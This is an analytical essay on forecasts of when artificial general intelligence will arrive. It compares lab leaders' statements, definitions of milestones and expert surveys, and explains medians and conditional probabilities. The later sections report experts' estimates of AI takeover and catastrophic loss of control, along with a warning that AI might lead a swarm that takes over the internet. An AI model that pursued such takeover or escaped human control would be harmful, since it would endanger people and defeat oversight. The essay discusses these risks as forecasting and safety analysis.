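# When artificial general intelligence will arrive: the forecasts of frontier AI researchers and of outside observers

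## What is being forecast, and who counts as an insider

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who study AI disagree, sometimes by decades, about when it will arrive. They use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, ideally with a probability for each date.

Three forecasts from 2026 show how widely timelines vary. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two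 to three years away (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry figures.

Some of that gap is a real disagreement about technology. Some of it is timing, since the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, half a year before the November estimates. A good deal of it arises because the forecasters were predicting different events and then reduced a wide range of possible dates to one.

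### The rival finishing lines

Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability), prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from late 2025, takes its definition of the term from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under that definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person working remotely can do, carries out tasks lasting weeks on its own, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

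Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025), his "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. In an older interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg described a test for the lower level. Testers would assemble a broad range of cognitive tests, confirm that the machine reaches human performance on all of them, and then look for a task on which it still falls short. If a serious search finds none, the machine qualifies as AGI at that level.

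The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones of increasing capability. An Automated Coder can replace a lab's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also replace the human researchers, meaning that a company would rather fire all of them than keep the world's best and give up its AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or surpasses the top human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that the group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. Superintelligence, the next milestone, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional.

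Large surveys of AI researchers use two older terms. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (quoted in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, 2026). "Full automation of labour" applies the same standard to every occupation.

| Milestone | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
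| Minimal AGI (Legg) | A typical person | The cognitive tasks people usually do | None |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best AI researchers | AI research and engineering | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, and costing at most five times as much to run as human labour |
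| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Nobel Prize winners | Most intellectual fields, and remote work generally | Millions of fast copies |
| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task, including physical ones | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |

Minimal AGI is the easiest of the broad milestones, because an AI could pass Legg's test and still be a mediocre accountant. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be brilliant at AI research but might know little about other fields, such as tax law. The two survey terms are the hardest as defined, because they include physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, which would require robots.

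The panel's definition requires less skill than TED-AI but is more demanding in every other respect. A system that a lab keeps for its own use does not count, nor does one that costs ten times as much as an employee. The panel's question also makes the forecast date later, because it asks when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2032 but thinks colleagues will be slow to agree that it has arrived should name a later year.

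So two people can agree on when AI will gain particular abilities and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose both expect an AI in 2028 that can do an ordinary office worker's thinking, and another in 2033 that can invent new physics. If one uses Legg's lower bar and the other his higher one, their AGI forecasts will be five years apart. A looser definition puts the date in the past. In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* reported that Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. Wording can affect forecasts even when the meaning barely changes. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the survey milestones for tasks and occupations should arrive at about the same time, yet researchers' median forecasts in a 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

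Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, up to the level of Einstein devising general relativity, and he has added physical skill to the definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current methods, accepts that definition outright, but in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) he expects no AGI this decade.

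### One belief, three headlines

A careful forecaster's belief about when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution rather than a single year. It divides 100% among all the possible dates, including "never". Here is an invented example for a forecaster looking ahead from the end of 2026.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
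| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 78% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year, the mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030. The chance of AGI within two years is 33%, so it will probably not come that soon. A journalist could truthfully report this person as saying "2027", "2030" or "probably not within two years". Someone planning for emergencies might care most about the 10th percentile, the date by which the forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance, which falls around July 2027. An average date can't be used, because it is undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

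The mode comes before the median because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. Ord reproduces an example from early 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and has a reputation for short timelines. For an AI equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would have summarized that curve better than "four years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five.

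The *AI 2027* scenario took its date from Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely year, or mode. When the group published forecasts of a later arrival some months afterward, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares the medians instead, and shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a real shift but a smaller one than the headlines implied. A median is also not a deadline, since even a well-calibrated forecaster sees events come later than the median half the time, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #194* (2026).

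Conditions get lost as well. The panel's 2050 is the median for experts who suppose that AGI does arrive before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a conditional 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so the overall median sits nearer 2057. (This is rough, since the middle answers to separate questions need not fit together exactly.)

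Many public statements include no probability. Redwood Research had to guess what Anthropic meant by "we expect", and settled on about 50%. Redwood's own estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%. In the sense that matters for the dispute between labs and their critics, a two-year timeline is the view that AGI will more likely than not arrive within about two years. The invented forecaster above does not hold that view, even though they consider 2027 the most likely year.

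### Time horizons, and AI that builds AI

Much of the argument for early dates rests on a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long human experts take to complete a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI fails more often as the tasks get longer. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. Task length means the time a human expert needs, so an AI with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

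A time horizon means little without its success rate. In late 2025, Redwood Research extrapolated METR's trend and projected horizons of about 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% for the end of 2026. In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. It is also hard to say what horizon would amount to AGI, or even to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam objects that real work is messier than the test tasks and that AI can handle only much shorter stretches of it.

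AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. This work includes writing code for experiments and choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, a skill called research taste. An AI could be superb at coding but still have poor research taste, so the AI Futures Project treats its Automated Coder and its Superhuman AI Researcher as separate milestones.

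Once AI does this work well, recursive self-improvement becomes possible: AI builds better AI, which then improves AI faster still. Progress accelerates if better AI raises the value of each experiment faster than good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, though progress would hit some physical limit first. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

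This is another way forecasters can agree and still name different years. Two of them may both expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but one may expect TED-AI a few months later and the other a decade later. Mowshowitz notes that the loop also has no clear starting moment. Some people forecast when humans will drop out of AI research, and others forecast when human decisions will no longer be able to change the outcome.

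### Who is inside

An insider is someone who now works at a frontier lab and has access to unreleased models or internal data. Amodei, Hassabis and Legg are insiders, and so are thousands of engineers whose forecasts nobody has published. Insiders do not all have the same information or hold the same views. Redwood Research cautions that Anthropic's official prediction may not be the view of most of its employees.

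Everyone else is an outsider, though some are very close to the labs. Former staff know how a lab works, but their knowledge goes out of date. Evaluators get temporary access on terms that the lab sets. In 2026, for example, METR staff spent months studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that would most interest a sceptic, from the published version. Academics may understand the methods deeply without having seen the newest models. Professional forecasters are practised at putting numbers on uncertain events. The best known are the superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Commentators such as Mowshowitz and Naam work from what the other groups publish.

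These groups overlap a good deal. Marcus is both an academic and a commentator. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts include technical staff at frontier labs, so their 2050 forecast partly reflects insiders' views. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo worked on governance research and scenario planning at OpenAI, rather than on training models. Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, comes from forecasting and ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, according to the biographies the two published with *AI 2027*.

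Kokotajlo's record shows how little the insider label can explain. Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2029 before the move to OpenAI. It dropped to 2027 around the time Kokotajlo joined in 2022, was still 2027 in January 2025, after Kokotajlo had left, and slipped to the end of 2030 within a year. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and the other AI Futures Project authors, all outsiders by then, gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while Hassabis, who had access to Google DeepMind's unreleased models, was saying 2028 or 2029.

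## What frontier lab leaders and staff say in public

### Anthropic's date, in two wordings

In late 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company Redwood Research knew of with an official timeline. On the web page that introduces its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The second wording is much weaker, because "could" and "as soon as" turn an expected date into an earliest plausible one, and without "early" the window runs to the end of 2027. But in the same submission Anthropic also predicted flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

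The definition is the same in both places and close to the one in Amodei's essay. It includes control of laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections, but leaves out the essay's millions of fast copies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

Amodei has also kept giving his own dates. At Davos in January 2025, he forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal. A year later, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, Fortune (2026) reported. In a February 2026 interview, he had a "hunch" that it would take one to three years, according to a summary by SmarterX, a firm that publishes AI news. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws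 (the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power) held for "only a year or two longer".

Amodei's Davos forecast runs from early 2027 to early 2028, and his June forecast from mid-2027 to mid-2028. His earliest date has moved some months later since the March 2025 forecast, while his latest date has stayed near 2028. Unlike several of his peers, he has not been moving his dates closer.

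His reasons have been stable too. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the February interview, Amodei described a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs, chiefly computing power, the amount and breadth of data, training time, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. He told Patel that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, now scales in the same way. Scores on mathematics contests, for instance, rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time raises them by about the same amount. He conceded that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people learn from far fewer, but guessed that this does not matter.

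Amodei also told Patel that progress since 2023 had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is a good record for a long-range technology forecast, but his current forecast looks only a year or two ahead, so an error of the same size would be as long as the forecast itself.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). This forecast concerns one dangerous ability, which an AI could have while falling well short of a Nobel laureate in biology.

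Dario Amodei's call to slow down complicates every forecast in this section. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all welcomed it, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly on hold at the time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two. If it does, AGI will arrive later than these people predicted even if they were right about the technology, so forecasters should state whether their dates assume a slowdown, which hardly any of them do.

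### OpenAI's goals

OpenAI publishes targets instead of an AGI date. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI also chose the goal and wrote the definition, so this is a company's account of its own progress. The account is fairly detailed and includes an unflattering figure. Over the previous six months, people had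 to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs such help can still meet the definition, because the definition allows for human direction.

OpenAI's second target is now set for March 2028. By then the company wants an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It reported "strong progress" but gave no probability of meeting the target, and a company can reasonably set a target that it has one chance in three of hitting. OpenAI also said that it does not yet know how to take recursive self-improvement all the way safely, and that it would slow or stop if the risk became unacceptable. A system that meets the target need not be AGI, and the same is true of the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI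 Researcher.

Altman's remarks about AGI itself are harder to use. In late 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the term was underdefined, and that he wished people could agree that AGI had already gone by. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis at Davos in January, Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term, according to the transcript that Marcus reproduces. *OpenAI新董事严厉警告：AI失控将是灾难性的，大多数人可能丧命* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that Altman went further in July 2026 and said that the singularity had arrived. The word usually refers to the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can predict or control. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its progress report that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy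 a system. The two statements conflict unless Altman means something much milder by "singularity".

### Hassabis moves closer, and so does Legg

Over the past year, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has revised his public forecast further than any other lab leader. The dates below come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) and from the transcripts quoted by Marcus.

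| When he spoke | His forecast for AGI | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026 (Davos) | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| About ten days after Google's May conference (Stanford) | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

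Reports of Hassabis's estimates vary more than the table shows. *The Wall Street Journal*, which published the October interview, gave his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, while other outlets quoted longer windows as late as February. His range still clearly moved closer between December and October, by about two years at the near end and about six at the far end, so most of the change came from slow scenarios that dropped out of his range. But a range given in an interview is imprecise, and Hassabis may still see some chance of AGI arriving in 2035.

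Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions. In May he told the news site Axios that current agents were essentially a practice run for AGI. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to treat that language with more caution than his numerical estimates.

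In an April interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis listed what he thought was missing for AGI. He first named continual learning, which means that a system keeps improving from experience on the job without its developers having to retrain it. He also named memory, because assistants lose track of important details over long tasks; reasoning, because a model that solves hard mathematics can still make elementary mistakes; and consistency. At Davos he had set a higher standard, saying that AI was "nowhere near" producing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and that robots were a long way from human physical skill.

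Better agents do not obviously resolve those objections. An agent that can work alone for a day is more autonomous, but the Davos objection was about invention. Part of the shift could also come from a change in definition, because the Free Press Journal's account of the October forecast describes AGI as the full range of human *cognitive* abilities and does not mention physical ones. If Hassabis no longer requires physical skill, some of the years he cut from his forecast were years he had allowed for robotics.

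His colleague Shane Legg's forecasts are easier to follow because he has kept the same milestone and date and given them a probability. In December 2025 Legg gave "minimal AGI", the level of a typical person, a 50% chance by 2028, which he described as roughly two years away. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure, according to CNA. On 25 November he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This is literally a two-year timeline, but it uses the most lenient definition of AGI in common use.

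Legg and Hassabis, both founders of DeepMind, may now disagree about when full AGI will arrive. The Decoder reported the gap Legg expects between the two levels of AGI, and counting that gap from 2028 puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Those dates fell well within the range Hassabis gave at Davos for much the same standard, but he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. Unless Legg now expects a shorter gap, his forecast is later than Hassabis's, despite his reputation for early forecasts.

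### Musk

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, makes the boldest claims and explains them the least. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". That is a higher level of skill than Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" requires, and the deadline was about sixteen months away. About three weeks later he allowed a little more time, predicting that AI would outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

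Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares the August claim with one from April 2024, when Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. That time Musk gave a reason, saying that the AI hardware coming online was growing tenfold every year, perhaps every six to nine months, and that there were many software breakthroughs as well. Marcus sees the two claims as the same prediction with a later date. The wording changed from a guess about intelligence to a flat statement about digital work, but both times Musk gave the end of the following year as the date.

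### What 1,171 employees signed

Staff below the top executives rarely speak about timelines on the record. The nearest thing to a collective statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared in July with signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The count later passed 1,200. Senior signatories include Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and John Schulman, chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines.

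They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause.

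The statement gives no date and does not mention AGI, so its signatures do not show that a thousand insiders expect AGI within two years, though people sometimes cite such lists as proof of that. Its only sentence about how near automation is describes what companies believe, and hedges with "could be close". Automating AI research might also lead to AGI quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on how strong the feedback is. Someone who gave automated research a one-in-ten chance in the next five years could sign in good faith, because precautions can be worthwhile against unlikely events.

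The personal comments beside the statement show a range of opinion. Zhao wrote that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had tested what AI can do for three years, called the recent pace a shock. But Laura Weidinger, also at Google, began with the condition "if it's true" that AI will be as transformational as electricity, and Schulman mostly wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

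The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights two more reluctant supporters. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. These disagreements are about policy. Only a handful of the comments address timing, and none of those quoted here gives a year.

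### Builders who expect a longer wait

Some current and former AI developers have given much later dates. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said that AI could take over the remaining work humans do within 10 to 20 years, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026). Chen was describing something close to full automation of labour, a harder milestone than AGI, so the remark is compatible with AGI arriving much sooner.

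Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought current agents lacked too many abilities, including continual learning, to do an employee's job. That November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and now head of the lab Safe Superintelligence, estimated to Patel that a system that learns as well as a person does and then surpasses people was 5 to 20 years away. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence however large they grow. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

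These forecasts date from 2025 and are not directly comparable with what lab leaders were saying in late 2026. In the winter of 2025 Hassabis was also saying five to ten years. Karpathy's decade was at the edge of that range, and Sutskever's range overlapped most of it. The main split among builders then separated Amodei and Musk from nearly everyone else named here, rather than believers from sceptics. Legg, who set a lower bar for AGI, was somewhere in between. Hassabis has since moved to Amodei and Musk's side. The 2025 interviews cannot show whether Karpathy or Sutskever would still give the same numbers after a year of faster progress.

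### Christiano and Cotra

Paul Christiano is hard to class as an insider or an outsider because he oversees a frontier lab but is not one of its researchers. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later led safety work at the US government's centre for AI standards, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he sits on the nonprofit's safety committee and attends the commercial company's board as a non-voting observer.

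In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) read OpenAI's March 2028 goal as a prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was "extremely uncertain", ranging from several months to several years. He wrote that within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve by more than they have since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago. He believes that this would produce superintelligence. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, or roughly 6% a year for the second and third years. He said he gave these numbers to convey his beliefs and did not derive them from a precise model.

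By November he sounded much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI ethics, Christiano said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop people going about normal life, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). That figure is five times the one he gave two months earlier, but it covers a broader event, since collateral damage could wreck ordinary life without any permanent loss of control. Some of the increase is probably a real change of mind and some comes from the different question, but we can't tell from his published words how much each contributed.

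Christiano also put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Wilkins opens the article by applying those odds to the next year or so, but Christiano named no period in the quoted remarks.

The probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe by a certain date sets only a minimum for the probability they give to AI capable of causing it by then. Anyone who gives a 20% chance to catastrophe within a year must give at least a 20% chance to AI that capable within a year. Christiano's probability for such AI could be 25% or 80%.

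Ajeya Cotra works at METR and so sees more of the labs than most outsiders. In November 2026 Mother Jones quoted Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" here means that the conclusion follows from extending a trend and is not necessarily what Cotra expects. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research that month, Cotra also called for far more and far better concrete evidence.

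Mother Jones considered the fear of an AI catastrophe by May 2027 an outlier even among people who worry about one, most of whom think it is more likely to come in a few years than in a few months. It also noted that Christiano and Cotra are married. Their views may well be right, but they should not count as two independent opinions.

### Who gets quoted

Among the lab leaders here, only Legg has given a probability and a date for a defined milestone. The rest say "expect", "could", "likely" or "a hunch", leaving listeners to guess the probability. Redwood Research found that Anthropic's phrases could mean anything from a 25% chance to a better than even one. An Anthropic leader who privately put the chance at 30% and one who put it at 70% could both have approved the company's March 2025 submission.

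These statements are therefore better evidence of how expectations are changing than of when AGI will arrive. When Hassabis shortens his estimate from 5–10 years to 2–3, or Legg raises his probability from 50% to 65%, the speaker's temperament and habits of phrasing stay much the same, so something else probably explains the change. A single bold date from Musk is less informative because he also gave bold dates before the recent progress.

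The people who speak publicly are not a representative sample of their colleagues. Reporters seek out chief executives, and an engineer who expects AGI in 2040 has little reason to say so and may need permission. *Pacing the Frontier* included employees much further down the ranks, but only 76 of its 1,171 signatories, about 6%, had a comment on its website, and nobody has published what the employees who declined to sign believe. Even if ten executives all say AGI is coming soon, thousands of researchers at their labs could think it will take a decade longer, and the executives' interviews would not show it.

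## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and safety specialists

Surveys include people whom reporters never interview, and all respondents answer the same questions. Most respondents expect AGI later than the lab leaders do. How much later depends on who answered, when they answered, and how the organisers worded the question.

### The panel's forecast without its condition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month. In the round of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' middle date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their middle date was 2047.

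Multiplying by 0.8 gives the rough overall chance for each date.

| Majority agrees that AGI exists by | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The median expert therefore thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not, although the Institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The one-in-five chance by 2039 also suggests that experts do not see AGI as a concern only for later generations. The results are harder to interpret because a footnote describes AGI as a system that beats *top* human performance at the vast majority of non-physical work, while the question set the bar at the 90th-percentile professional.

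Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2081. The 2026 answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The two groups used different definitions of AGI, which may explain some of the shift.

The panel also rated AI on a scale of social impact devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the panel's median of 20% for AGI by 2039, though a few very high answers can pull up an average. Still, some panellists seem to expect AI to have enormous effects before the panel would call it AGI.

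Their views on impact changed slowly. The Institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, and 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer.

### Published researchers: from 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and, more recently, in a leading journal. In 2016, 352 of them took part, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2061. AI Impacts has run three more rounds since then.

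| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, in which researchers also gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. AI Impacts released the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For that round it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

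The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then became 13 years earlier over fourteen months, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the following fourteen months, it became another five years earlier.

This makes the age of the answers a serious problem. The newest were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. If the forecast date had kept moving at its most recent pace, it would have reached about 2034 by then. That extrapolation is crude, and the pace may well have changed, but a good part of the gap between researchers and lab leaders could exist because the researchers answered in 2024 and the lab leaders gave their forecasts in 2026. The Institute's panel has the same problem to a lesser degree. In May 2026, before the panel's round had closed, METR reported a time horizon close to what the median expert had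 forecast for the end of the year.

### Why "tasks" and "occupations" came out 69 years apart

Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The definition AI Impacts used requires only that suitable machines "could be built" for any occupation, so slow adoption can't explain why respondents expected full automation later. AI Impacts also assigned people to one question or the other at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and a difference between them can't explain the gap either.

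Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap, but they pointed to two differences between the sets of questions. They told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs.

The first difference seems too small to explain a gap of 69 years, unless researchers privately expect a catastrophe or a ban. The second is a more plausible explanation. Someone who has just pictured a machine doing a surgeon's job has obstacles in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may think of software and benchmark scores. Respondents may also have taken "automation" to mean that machines actually replace the workers, regardless of the definition given.

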